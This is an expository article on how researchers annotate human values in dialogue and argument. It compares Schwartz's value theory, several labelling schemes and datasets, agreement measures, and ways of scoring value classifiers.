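# Annotating human values in dialogue and training value classifiers

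## What it means to label a value in an utterance

Value annotation means marking text with the human values it expresses. An annotator reads a sentence, a chat message or a whole conversation and records which values it appeals to, such as security or achievement. With enough labelled examples, researchers can train a classifier, a program that assigns the same labels to new text, and run it over more material than any team could read. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, mention uses such as auditing social media feeds and aligning generative AI with particular values. Their own system goes through people's chat histories and shows them which values they express to which friends, relatives and colleagues.

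Much of this work takes its categories, the value dimensions, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. (A later version has nineteen narrower ones.)

Little of the labelled text is conversation. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made the *VALUENET* dataset for dialogue systems, but it contains no dialogues. Each of its 21,374 items describes a situation in one sentence of about a dozen words, and crowdworkers judged how that situation bears on one value. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, similarly criticize earlier work in general for treating values as labels on isolated texts.

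The ValueNet paper opens with a short exchange in which a robot invites someone called Jerry for beers and Jerry answers, "You know that is tempting but is not good for our fitness." Qiu and colleagues suggest that the robot could infer from this that Jerry prefers a healthy and self-disciplined life, and could propose healthier options in future. That inference may be right, but twelve words are little evidence for it, and whether a label can support it depends on what the annotator was trying to record.

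### What counts as a value

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or a group. Security and independence are transsituational because people pursue them across many situations. Schwartz's own examples of things that are not values are thirst and a preference for blue ties. A preference for blue ties applies to only one sort of object and doesn't help predict how someone will vote or bring up children.

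Jerry's liking for beer is a preference too. The concern for fitness is a better candidate for a value, since Schwartz's theory includes "healthy" among the items that go with security. But anyone who labels a single refusal with a value is inferring a general goal from one situation, however carefully they annotate.

Emotions are easy to confuse with values because the two often occur together. Schwartz (2022) writes that values become infused with feeling when activated. Anger in an utterance therefore suggests that some value is at stake but gives little indication of which one, since people get angry about a threat to their family and about a promotion that went to somebody else. Each kind of label can still help predict the other. When Qiu and colleagues fed value scores into a classifier for 32 emotions, its accuracy rose from 42.9 to 45.7 per cent.

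A norm concerns a specific action, and people can follow the same norm because of different values. A player might obey "Don't drink the night before a match" to stay healthy, to win, or because the coach expects it. A value label also leaves open whether the behaviour is right. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly for its task, in which people and language models name the value that a short Russian text expresses without judging its moral acceptability.

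The topic of an utterance does not determine which values it expresses. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, point out that a sentence can convey the security of society through a claim about migration without naming security. Another sentence about migration might appeal to equality, or to no value at all. Topics do make some values more likely. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, relied on this when they selected posts on social, ethical, moral and political subjects from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and dropped posts on subjects such as sport. That is a sensible way to find material, but it does not identify the values expressed in a post.

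### Four questions behind one label

An annotator who labels Jerry's reply "security" may mean only that the words appeal to security, because Jerry gives fitness as a reason and fitness belongs with health. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) defines "value expression" as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value. In this sense, a speaker can express a value without being sincere. Someone who loathes exercise and just wants to get rid of the robot could have said exactly what Jerry said. Accordingly, Li and colleagues, who study debates, say they measure appeals in the text and do not infer beliefs, whether the debater is a person or a language model.

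Another annotator may record direction, meaning whether the text presents the value as served or harmed. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition for value classifiers, had one sub-task for finding the values a sentence refers to and another for deciding whether each reference at least partly attains or constrains the value. Touché (2024) gives the example of a sentence about out-of-control defence spending, where the value is "Power: Resources" and the direction is "(partially) constrained".

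Direction is hard to label because an event and the speaker's attitude to it can point opposite ways. In "Shamefully, the ministry has scrapped the safety inspections," the decision harms security, while the speaker defends it. Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (2024), who describe the same competition task, say that a text attains a value if it supports the value and constrains the value if it hinders it. Read literally, that rule puts the ministry sentence under "attained", but an annotator who looks at the event would put it under "constrained". Jerry's exchange raises the same problem, since the beer serves pleasure and harms health, and the refusal does the reverse. A plus or a minus therefore means little unless the annotator knows whether to judge the event or the speaker's attitude.

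To find out whether Jerry *holds* the value, psychologists would normally ask him. Schwartz's 1994 survey lists 56 specific values, and respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to −1 (opposed to my values). Jerry could rate "enjoying life" a 6 and "healthy" a 3 and still turn down a beer, so his refusal is weak evidence of the values he holds. Silence is even weaker evidence, since in many conversations a given value has no reason to come up. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh account for this by marking a value with an X when a comment does not express it. They stress that the X means an absence of evidence, not that the speaker cares little about the value. Koo and colleagues also avoid claims about held values. They use the term "demonstrated values" for those a person expresses within one relationship, and they do not treat any relationship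 as showing the more authentic person.

The annotator's own values can also affect the label, so a fitness enthusiast and someone who runs a pub might well label Jerry differently. Epstein and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X for nineteen values. For eight of those values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly people held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post.

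Labeling a chatbot's reply often means deciding which value it puts first. "Go on, one won't hurt" ranks pleasure above health, while "There's a juice bar next door" ranks health above pleasure. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) applies value labels to advice, using definitions that its annotators adjusted over several rounds alongside an automatic judge. Hedonism counts only when enjoyment is the main goal, so comfort and stress relief do not qualify, and neither does suggesting the juice bar. A reply may also put no particular value first. When Li and colleagues compared human debates in Chinese with machine-written debates on the same topics, the machine-written ones generally invoked as many values or more, but put less emphasis on any one value within each utterance.

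### The forms a label can take

The simplest kind of label records whether or not each value is present. Yeste and Rosso use it for sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Their scheme is multi-label, so a sentence can have any number of values, including none. About half of the sentences have none, and only about 6 per cent have more than one. To get a yes or no for each value, they merged the labels "attained" and "constrained", so a sentence praising tradition gets the same label as one about its ruin.

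Intensity scales preserve more information. Epstein and colleagues' raters scored each value from 0 to 6. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh combined intensity with the speaker's stance, using X for "not expressed", 0 for opposition, 1 for weak endorsement and 2 for strong endorsement. They later merged 1 and 2, partly because readers disagree so much about fine distinctions. Koo and colleagues' scale runs from 1, the inverse of the value, to 5, with a separate code for "no data". They needed this code because, in pilot tests without it, language models gave low ratings to values that had not come up.

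These numbers mean different things in different datasets. ValueNet's crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated", which Qiu and colleagues coded as +1, −1 and 0. A zero means "unrelated" in ValueNet but "opposed" in Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh's data, so anyone who pooled the two without recoding would treat ValueNet's "unrelated" labels as "opposed".

Chetvergov and colleagues, by contrast, had annotators pick only the most prominent of the ten values for each text. This multi-class scheme gives every text exactly one category, even if it hardly expresses a value or expresses two equally. Li and colleagues instead use a distribution. An automatic annotator gives each value a score between 0 and 1, and dividing each score by the sum of all ten yields shares that add up to 1. If Jerry's reply scored 0.8 for security, 0.4 for hedonism, 0.4 for conformity and 0 for the other values, the first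 three shares would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A text that expressed the same values much more faintly, with scores of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04, would get the same shares, so the distribution shows the balance between values but not their strength.

The value descriptions in the ValueNet paper list "self-discipline" under conformity, and Qiu and colleagues describe Jerry as "self-disciplined", which supports the conformity label. The definition fits less well, because conformity means holding back impulses that might upset or harm others or break social expectations, and Jerry's restraint mainly protects Jerry. The word "our" also brings in somebody else's fitness, so an annotator could make a case for benevolence. The readings below are illustrations, and a reasonable person could dispute most of them.

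| Form of label | Jerry's reply, on one plausible reading |
|---|---|
| Presence | Security and hedonism: yes. Conformity: arguable. The rest: no |
| Direction, judging the beer | Hedonism +1, security −1 |
| Direction, judging the refusal | Hedonism −1, security +1 |
| Intensity, 0 to 6 | Security 4, hedonism 2, conformity 2 |
| One main category | Security |
| Distribution | Security 0.5, hedonism 0.25, conformity 0.25 |

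The temptation disappears completely from the single main category. For a robot that wants to plan a pleasant evening, that is a real loss.

### The unit of text and the turn before it

An utterance is what one speaker says in one turn. Without the rest of the exchange, the word "that" in Jerry's utterance has nothing to refer to. The mention of fitness still suggests health, but an annotator can no longer tell what was tempting. The same words would also express different values in other exchanges. If the other speaker had offered a promotion with seventy-hour weeks, Jerry's reply would set health against achievement, and hedonism would no longer apply. If the offer had been a night swim to an island, the temptation would come from stimulation. If a coach had just reminded the team that nobody drinks before the final, conformity would be a strong candidate for the main value rather than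 a stretch.

The text that gets the label can differ from the text that the annotator sees. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh label one comment at a time but give the language model that does the labelling the whole preceding conversation. Epstein and colleagues showed raters a reply together with the post it answered. Yeste and Rosso label single sentences, and they tested whether classifiers do better when given the full document instead. This raised the macro-F1 (an accuracy measure, explained below) of two fine-tuned classifiers by 2.5 and 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, but showed no consistent benefit for language models working from instructions alone. They tested only news and manifestos. Context probably matters more in conversation, where people often say things like "that" and "no, me neither", which are hard to interpret without the earlier turns.

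The labeled unit can be smaller or larger than a turn. Li and colleagues start with argumentative units, each a claim paired with one premise. They average these into a value distribution for the utterance, then for each side and for the whole debate. Koo and colleagues think a turn is usually too small, because values "emerge across turns in an ongoing exchange". They split chat logs wherever two hours pass without a message and label each piece as a whole, for one target speaker. In their pilot tests, cutoffs under an hour split continuous conversations, and cutoffs over four hours merged unrelated ones.

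The rule for combining evidence matters more as the unit gets larger. Suppose that two turns later Jerry says, "Oh, go on then, who cares about fitness." Labels on utterances would record an appeal to health and then a dismissal of it. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh keep a running score per value for each speaker in a thread, and reset it to 0 when the speaker explicitly rejects the value. An average over turns would give a mixture of security and hedonism. A single label for the whole conversation might just be "hedonism", because Jerry chose the beer in the end.

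### How far annotators agree

Annotation usually starts with written definitions and worked examples. Several people then label the same texts independently, and the researchers check how often their labels match, which is called inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage overstates how reliable the labels are, because people who choose labels at random will still agree some of the time, and more often when there are fewer labels.

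Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. It estimates how often annotators would coincide if each drew answers at random, in the proportions in which the whole group used them. It then expresses the observed agreement as a share of the room left above that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In ValueNet, with three possible answers, raw agreement was 64.9 per cent and Fleiss's kappa was 0.48. In Chetvergov and colleagues' Russian data, with ten possible answers, two annotators chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts, but the kappa was 0.58. The kappa was higher because less agreement was expected by chance. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 32 per cent in ValueNet and about 10 per cent in the Russian data.

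Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare values. If two annotators each marked a random 2 per cent of sentences as hedonism, they would agree on about 96 per cent of sentences, nearly always because neither had marked hedonism, but their kappa would be about zero.

Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction but starts from disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the texts, and subtracts the result from 1. It also handles missing ratings and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so on a scale from 0 to 6, a 5 against a 6 can count for less than a 0 against a 6. Neither coefficient corrects for mistakes that annotators share. If every annotator treats self-discipline as a sure sign of conformity, they will agree perfectly about Jerry, though they may all be wrong.

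### Training a classifier and scoring it

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into numbers while relating each word to the others. Its developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by making it predict missing or following words. Fine-tuning continues that training on labelled examples of one task. For values, researchers add an output for each value, run thousands of labelled sentences through the network, measure how far the outputs are from the annotators' labels, and repeatedly adjust the network's weights to shrink the difference. Yeste and Rosso's fine-tuned models produce nineteen probabilities per sentence, and their threshold of 0.18 turns each probability into a yes or a no. The network learns to reproduce the labels, so if the annotators recorded which value the words appeal to, further training on those labels won't make the output measure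 which values Jerry holds.

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its answers with human labels on texts that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of answers that match. For a given value, precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

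Here is a made-up test set of 100 utterances, each with one main value.

| Classifier's answer | Truly security (60) | Truly achievement (35) | Truly hedonism (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 57 | 2 | 5 |
| Achievement | 3 | 33 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier gets 57 + 33 = 90 answers right, an accuracy of 90 per cent. For security, precision is 57/64 and recall is 57/60, which gives an F1 of 0.92. The F1 for achievement is 0.93. The classifier finds none of the five hedonism cases, so recall is zero and F1 is zero by convention. Macro-F1 is (0.92 + 0.93 + 0) / 3, or 0.62. Missing every hedonism case lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, but it lowers macro-F1 by a third of its maximum value.

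Value labels can be very sparse in real data. Yeste and Rosso's test sentences have an average of 0.58 labels each, out of nineteen possible. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right on 97 per cent of its yes-or-no decisions but would never find a value, so they report macro-F1.

Precision and recall can also differ widely for a single value. Across the twenty language models that Chetvergov and colleagues analysed, universalism had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.48. When the models answered "universalism" they were usually right, but they missed more than half of the texts that expressed it. The overall accuracy of 68 per cent does not reveal this gap.

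In ValueNet's results, BART's F1 of 0.00 on the "no" answers is probably a reporting error rather than a sign that the model missed the whole category. BART had the highest accuracy on the original dataset, at 0.67. The precision and recall of the other models imply that nearly half of the test items were "no", so a model that missed all of them could not have scored much above 0.50. BART was the only transformer that Qiu and colleagues trained to choose between three separate classes, and its classes most likely ended up under the wrong column headings.

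## How the value dimensions are defined

Annotators can only record a value if their scheme has a category for it. In Schwartz's scheme, Jerry's remark about beer and fitness sets hedonism against security. A scheme for chatbot data puts both pleasure and fitness under well-being, so annotators using it can't record that conflict. The choice of categories therefore limits what can be recorded, however well people or classifiers apply them.

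### Ten values on a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives the ten values from three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need for coordination and group survival, since neither would last if nobody held back impulses that hurt others. Schwartz defines each value by its central goal. The table lists these goals, with the narrower values that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later distinguished in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012).

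| Value | Goal | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | Personal; societal |
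| Tradition | Commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that might upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

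The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. Tradition and conformity share a slice, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning one action can usually serve both, while values far apart tend to conflict. For example, defying an authority serves self-direction and stimulation at the expense of conformity. Working for personal success may also bring social standing, but it leaves less time for people who need help.

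Two contrasts summarise the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. According to Schwartz and colleagues, it lies nearer to openness in about two thirds of samples, but Qiu and colleagues list it only under self-enhancement in ValueNet. Totals by group therefore count every hedonism label in ValueNet as self-enhancement, and moving hedonism to openness would change them.

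The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires. Multidimensional scaling turns people's ratings into a map that places items close together if the same people tend to rate them highly. Schwartz reports support for the predicted structure in samples from 67 nations. The circle also predicts that correlations between values and an opinion should fall steadily in both directions from the value that fits the opinion best. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, conformity and tradition correlated with opposition to letting gay people live as they wish, and hedonism and universalism correlated with support.

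Researchers in 18 countries added survey items that they thought the ten values might be missing. The new items correlated with the existing values as expected and gave no evidence of an eleventh, though nobody can prove that the ten cover everything.

All of this concerns how people rate values, and the pattern may differ in text. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset behind the Touché competition, for which researchers who study values labelled 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Many pairs of values fit the circle's predictions. For instance, conformity seldom appeared with stimulation, or universalism with achievement. But sentences expressing hedonism were 2.41 times as likely as chance would predict to express tradition too, although Schwartz describes the conflict between these two values as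 near-universal. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to passages about festivals and national celebrations, where people keep a custom by enjoying themselves. Few sentences had more than one label, so these ratios rest on a small part of the data.

### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz and colleagues quote a 1992 statement that the division of values into ten "is arbitrary", and Schwartz never claimed that there are exactly ten. They compare values to colours, which shade into one another. Red and blue are really different, but the spectrum has no definite point where orange begins. Annotators will therefore find some texts that fall on a boundary between values, however careful the definitions are.

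To make the 2012 version, Schwartz and colleagues looked for separable parts in each value's definition and checked the possible splits against maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries. They then gave a new 57-item questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. In 80 per cent of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values each occupied a separate region of the map. The order of the values matched the prediction less well, with benevolence and universalism largely swapping places in all 15 samples. Schwartz and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for the swap.

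The finer division is useful when the parts of a value behave differently. In one cited study from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while caring about personal security made no difference. A single security label would have hidden this. However, annotators agree somewhat less when they use the finer division. In the *ValuesML* data, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.546 for the ten values and 0.486 for the nineteen.

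Two of the nineteen values, face and humility, are hard to map back to the ten. Face, which lies between power and security, means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation. Humility means accepting one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. The older questionnaires counted humble attitudes as tradition, although the definition of tradition never mentioned them. Schwartz and colleagues recommend counting face as security and humility as conformity. Scharfbillig and colleagues agree on humility but count face as power. A sentence about restoring a party's good name could therefore be labeled "security" in one ten-value dataset and "power" in another, even if everyone agreed about what it meant.

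The 2012 results also weaken the case for labelling Jerry's concern for fitness "security". In 45 per cent of 255 samples, the health item in Schwartz's older survey lay far from security on the map. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. They did not give health a category, though, so annotators still have to choose one for it.

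### Fifty-four values for arguments

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, wanted categories that crowdworkers could apply to short arguments, each with a conclusion and a premise that supports or attacks it. They took 45 specific values from Schwartz's work and compared them with a sample of their arguments and with three other lists: the Rokeach Value Survey, the Life Values Inventory and the World Values Survey. Based on this comparison, they added nine values, including privacy, courage and a comfortable life.

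Each of the 54 values has a name that begins with "be" or "have", so that it fits into a question. Annotators imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and decided whether the answer might be "Because it is good to have good health." This is a sensible way to identify the goal behind a policy. The list also suits Jerry because it includes "have good health", "have pleasure" and "be self-disciplined", and an annotator could tick all three without deciding whether fitness is a kind of security.

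The scheme settles this afterwards, by sorting the 54 values into 20 categories. Nineteen of these are Schwartz's. The other, "universalism: objectivity", contains "be logical" and "have an objective view", the only added values without a direct link to Schwartz's three requirements. An argument automatically gets a category if it has any of that category's values. Nobody mentioned a rule in Jerry's case, but his self-discipline would still be categorized as "conformity: rules".

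This automatic step can change what a category means. "Have a comfortable life" belongs to personal security and was the third most common value in the 5,020 American arguments, at about 20 per cent. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of an argument that social media is good because it makes life easier, which their scheme counts as an appeal to personal security. In the 2012 theory, personal security means safety in one's immediate environment, which does not include convenience.

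Kiesel and colleagues also invited annotators to point out missing values and received 48 suggestions, such as "be fair" and "be modern". Existing values, alone or in combination, covered most of them. So Schwartz's list covers most of what people appeal to in these arguments, but not all of it. About one American argument in eight appealed to having an objective view, which is not on the list.

### Seven categories for chatbot data

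In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied preference data, the conversations with preferred and rejected replies that developers use to train chatbots. They made their own value categories from academic philosophy and related fields. They searched nine journals for "human value" and narrowed 2,361 papers to the 120 they judged relevant to AI. They then gave each paper one dominant value and grouped similar values.

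| Category | What it covers | An exchange with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Information for immediate use | A user asks where to get a flu vaccination nearby |
| Wisdom/knowledge | Knowledge for deeper understanding | A user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty/accountability | Obligations to society and at work | A user wants to rob a dentist and the assistant objects |
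| Civility/tolerance | Character and attitude towards others | The assistant declines to add to an ethnic insult |
| Empathy/helpfulness | Understanding someone's situation and helping | A user asks for help with anxiety around people |
| Well-being/peace | Physical, mental and emotional thriving | A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds |
| Justice/human and animal rights | Respect for the rights of people and animals | A user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant questions it |

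Well-being includes pleasure, fitness and security, so both sides of Jerry's dilemma fall under it. An annotator who noticed the self-control could also choose wisdom, which includes discipline, or civility, which includes restraint. There is no category for power or tradition.

The examples are also inconsistent about whose value the label describes. The person who wants to rob a dentist shows no sense of duty, so that label can only fit the assistant's reply, while the label for the flu question fits only the user.

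### Is information seeking a value?

Obi and colleagues separate information seeking from wisdom by urgency and specificity. Someone who asks for directions to the airport is seeking information, while someone who wants to understand how rain forms is seeking wisdom. By that rule, their military example is puzzling. "Which branch has the most personnel?" is a specific question with a one-word answer, and nothing in it suggests a wish for deeper understanding. Wisdom fits only because no immediate use is visible, though the user might have been deciding where to enlist. The question about losing ten pounds is as practical as the one about the vaccine, but it got a different label.

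The five annotators learned to apply these distinctions in the same way, with an alpha of 0.85 on 200 test items, which shows that the rules are learnable. Annotators could agree this closely even if the rules didn't separate two different values.

By Schwartz's definition, information seeking probably isn't a value, because the information is usually a means to some other goal. A person who asks where to get a flu vaccination wants to avoid flu. Kiesel and colleagues' question of why something is good leads to the same conclusion. It is good to know where the clinic is because it is good to have good health. Information seeking is better understood as a type of request. Wisdom is more plausibly a value, because some people pursue understanding for its own sake, and Schwartz counts curiosity under self-direction.

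The category is reasonable to track because Obi and colleagues are auditing data that shapes an assistant, and providing accurate information could be a standing aim for an assistant even when it is only a means for the user. But the category then describes the assistant's job, so its frequency needs careful interpretation. Information seeking and wisdom together account for 68 per cent of the 6,501 exchanges that the team labelled by hand, mostly because people use chatbots to ask questions. Many of those questions may also involve health, money or family, but each exchange could have only one label.

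### Boundaries between neighbouring values

Schwartz's own boundaries can be just as hard to apply, because they often depend on why someone does something.

Power and achievement both concern social esteem, but Schwartz defines achievement as demonstrating successful performance and power as gaining or keeping a dominant position. "I got the promotion because my figures were the best" expresses achievement, and "Now they'll have to listen to me" expresses power. "I got the promotion!" could express either. The 2012 definition of achievement dropped competence and kept only success in the eyes of others, but Kiesel and colleagues still include "be capable" under achievement. Someone who learns the cello with no wish to impress anybody would fit their category but not the 2012 definition. In the 2012 scheme, the closest match is self-direction of thought, which includes cultivating one's abilities.

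Conformity and tradition both mean submitting to external expectations. In conformity, these come from people such as parents, teachers and bosses, and may change, while in tradition they come from customs and beliefs of the past. "I'm fasting because Mum would be upset if I didn't" expresses conformity, and "I'm fasting because our family always has" expresses tradition. Schwartz concedes that the two are especially close but separates them because of empirical findings. Those findings don't help an annotator who reads only "I'm fasting this week", which could express either value.

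Benevolence and conformity differ almost entirely in motive. A person who says "Of course I'll help you move house" may care about the friend, or may be afraid of looking selfish. Schwartz would call the first motive benevolence and the second conformity, but one offer of help can easily come from both. In some samples from the 2012 data, interpersonal conformity moved away from the other conservation values and towards self-transcendence. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that people may avoid upsetting others partly out of concern for them.

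A multi-label scheme lets annotators record both values, while a single-label scheme makes them guess. Scharfbillig and colleagues reduced the guessing by telling annotators to prefer the value that the text expresses most directly. The offer to help with the move would then usually count as benevolence. This rule makes labels more consistent, but it probably undercounts conformity in polite conversation, because people rarely say that they are only being polite.

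Benevolence and universalism are easier to separate because a text often makes clear who benefits. Benevolence concerns one's own circle, while universalism concerns everybody.

### A tested theory or a list made for the data

Schwartz's theory has the advantage of connecting labels to other research. Forty-one of Kiesel and colleagues' 54 values have a link to the World Values Survey, which has data on people's priorities in 51 territories. Researchers can therefore compare the values people in a country appeal to in arguments with the ones they endorse in the survey.

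The theory also makes predictions that can be used to test labels. When Scharfbillig and colleagues compared party manifestos, ecological parties appealed most to protecting nature and conservative parties to tradition. The opposite result would have been good reason to suspect the labels. The seven categories of *Value Imprint* have no comparable structure, so it is harder to see what result would count against them.

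A broad list also makes it easier to see which values are missing from a set of chats. An annotator using Schwartz's values can find that the chats contain no appeals to power. Obi and colleagues' categories don't include power, so an annotator using only those couldn't tell whether such appeals were absent.

A purpose-built list may be preferable because Schwartz's theory describes what motivates people, and it doesn't fit some important aspects of an assistant's behaviour well. Obi and colleagues give accountability and the moderation of offensive content as examples. If an assistant refuses to reveal somebody's medical records, their scheme clearly classes this as duty, which includes confidentiality. An annotator using Schwartz's values would have to choose between following rules, protecting people's welfare and perhaps personal security, none of which quite fits.

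Obi and colleagues drew their list from philosophy papers, mostly Western ones, that they selected using their own judgement, rather than from chats. Researchers at Anthropic did draw a list of values from conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Such a list will fit the conversations it came from, but this is little evidence that it would fit others.

Kiesel and colleagues' method seems the best of these options. They started from a tested theory, checked it against a sample of the texts they wanted to label, and recorded which values they added and where those values came from, so a reader who doesn't consider a comfortable life a form of security can remove that value and recount.

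### Moral foundations theory

The main rival to Schwartz's theory in this field is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. It explains moral judgements by a few intuitions, usually five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People typically feel these intuitions when they think someone has done wrong. A foundation is therefore narrower than a value. Care is a reaction to suffering or cruelty, while benevolence is a goal that someone might pursue even when nobody has done anything cruel.

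Scharfbillig and colleagues give three reasons for choosing Schwartz's theory of values for their work on political texts. The theory covers goals outside morality, such as power. Its circular structure gives them predictions to test. It has also been supported in hundreds of samples from over 80 countries, whereas the evidence that moral foundations generalise across cultures is more mixed.

The first reason is the most convincing for conversation. Jerry's reply is about beer and fitness and accuses nobody, so an annotator with only the five foundations would probably leave it blank. The other two reasons are weaker than they look because they rest mainly on questionnaires. The circle's predictions held only partly in text, as the sentences about festivals show. Annotators can also struggle to apply a theory to sentences even when it is robust across cultures in surveys.

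A defender of moral foundations could add that a theory about reactions to wrongdoing suits political language well, because political language is full of accusations. Scharfbillig and colleagues themselves accept that the foundations work well for identifying moralised language. Researchers who use them also commonly divide each foundation into a "virtue" and a "vice" side, so kindness and cruelty both come under care but get different labels. These labels show a form of direction, which Schwartz-based schemes have to add as a separate step.

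The moral foundations seem hard to annotate, even though there are only five. Kiesel and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to sort arguments by foundation, in which annotators agreed poorly because the foundations were so vague.

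## How people annotate values in conversation and argument

To build a value dataset, researchers choose texts, find people to label them, decide what to ask those people, and turn the answers into final labels. Researchers handled these steps very differently for ValueNet, *Value Imprint*, ValuesML and the argument collection in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024). That collection builds on an earlier dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22, in which crowdworkers labeled 5,270 arguments with Kiesel and colleagues' 54 values.

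| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | What they answered | Values per text in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 one-sentence situations | 443 crowdworkers, four per situation | Yes, no or unrelated, for one given value | One, scored +1, 0 or −1 |
| Value Imprint | 6,501 exchanges with a chatbot | Five researchers | The dominant value out of seven | Exactly one |
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments | Crowdworkers, three per argument | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Usually several |
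| ValuesML | 74,231 sentences from news and manifestos | 66 experts, usually two per text | Highlighted passages, each with a value and a direction | None or one, rarely more |

Only Value Imprint consists of conversations.

### Choosing the texts

Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a third of texts have identifiable value content, so annotators working through a random sample would spend much of their time on texts without any, such as stock market reports and football results. Most teams therefore search for texts that are likely to express values, and their search method affects what they find.

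Qiu and colleagues used keywords to find examples of each value in Social-Chem-101, a large collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them. For each value, they searched for words in Schwartz's definition, words that people associate with those, and words that a language model places close to them. A search for benevolence with words like "loyal" and "forgiving" would find "being loyal to a friend who lies" but could easily miss "driving my brother to the airport at four in the morning". The method favours texts that name the value, which is a problem for studying conversation, where people rarely name the values they act on.

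The keyword search also determined which value the workers judged. Schwartz's items for security include "clean", so the search could return "refusing to clean up after my roommate" as a security item. Workers could answer "unrelated", but they would not then be asked about benevolence or conformity, which fit the situation better. If a ValueNet item has no conformity label, workers were usually never asked whether it involved conformity.

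For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues relied on human judgement instead. For seven of the nine languages, they drew 32,500 news articles at random and narrowed these to about 600 on political topics. The leader of each language team then picked up to 300 that looked "value-laden", starting from short excerpts. Scharfbillig and colleagues also added 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties. Selecting articles this way doesn't depend on particular words, but an article whose values only emerge in the final paragraph was less likely to be picked. They say the result does not represent news in general, so the share of sentences with a value in ValuesML can't serve as an estimate for newspapers.

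Obi and colleagues took their 6,501 exchanges from Anthropic's preference data, which has about 169,000 pairs of conversations, and they don't describe searching for value-laden exchanges. That probably kept the sample closer to what people ask chatbots, but it left few examples of rare categories, with 2,403 exchanges under information seeking and only 203 under justice and rights.

Crowdworkers wrote most of the arguments in Webis-ArgValues-22 for an earlier project, in which each gave one argument for and one against an assigned topic, such as whether to adopt an austerity regime. Kiesel and colleagues kept the arguments that at least half of the raters thought good enough to use in a speech. These make up 5,020 of the dataset's 5,270 arguments, and with later additions the same source accounts for 79 per cent of Touché23-ValueEval. The writers were not replying to anyone and had no relationship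 to protect, so the texts are weak evidence of how people bring up values when doing so may annoy someone.

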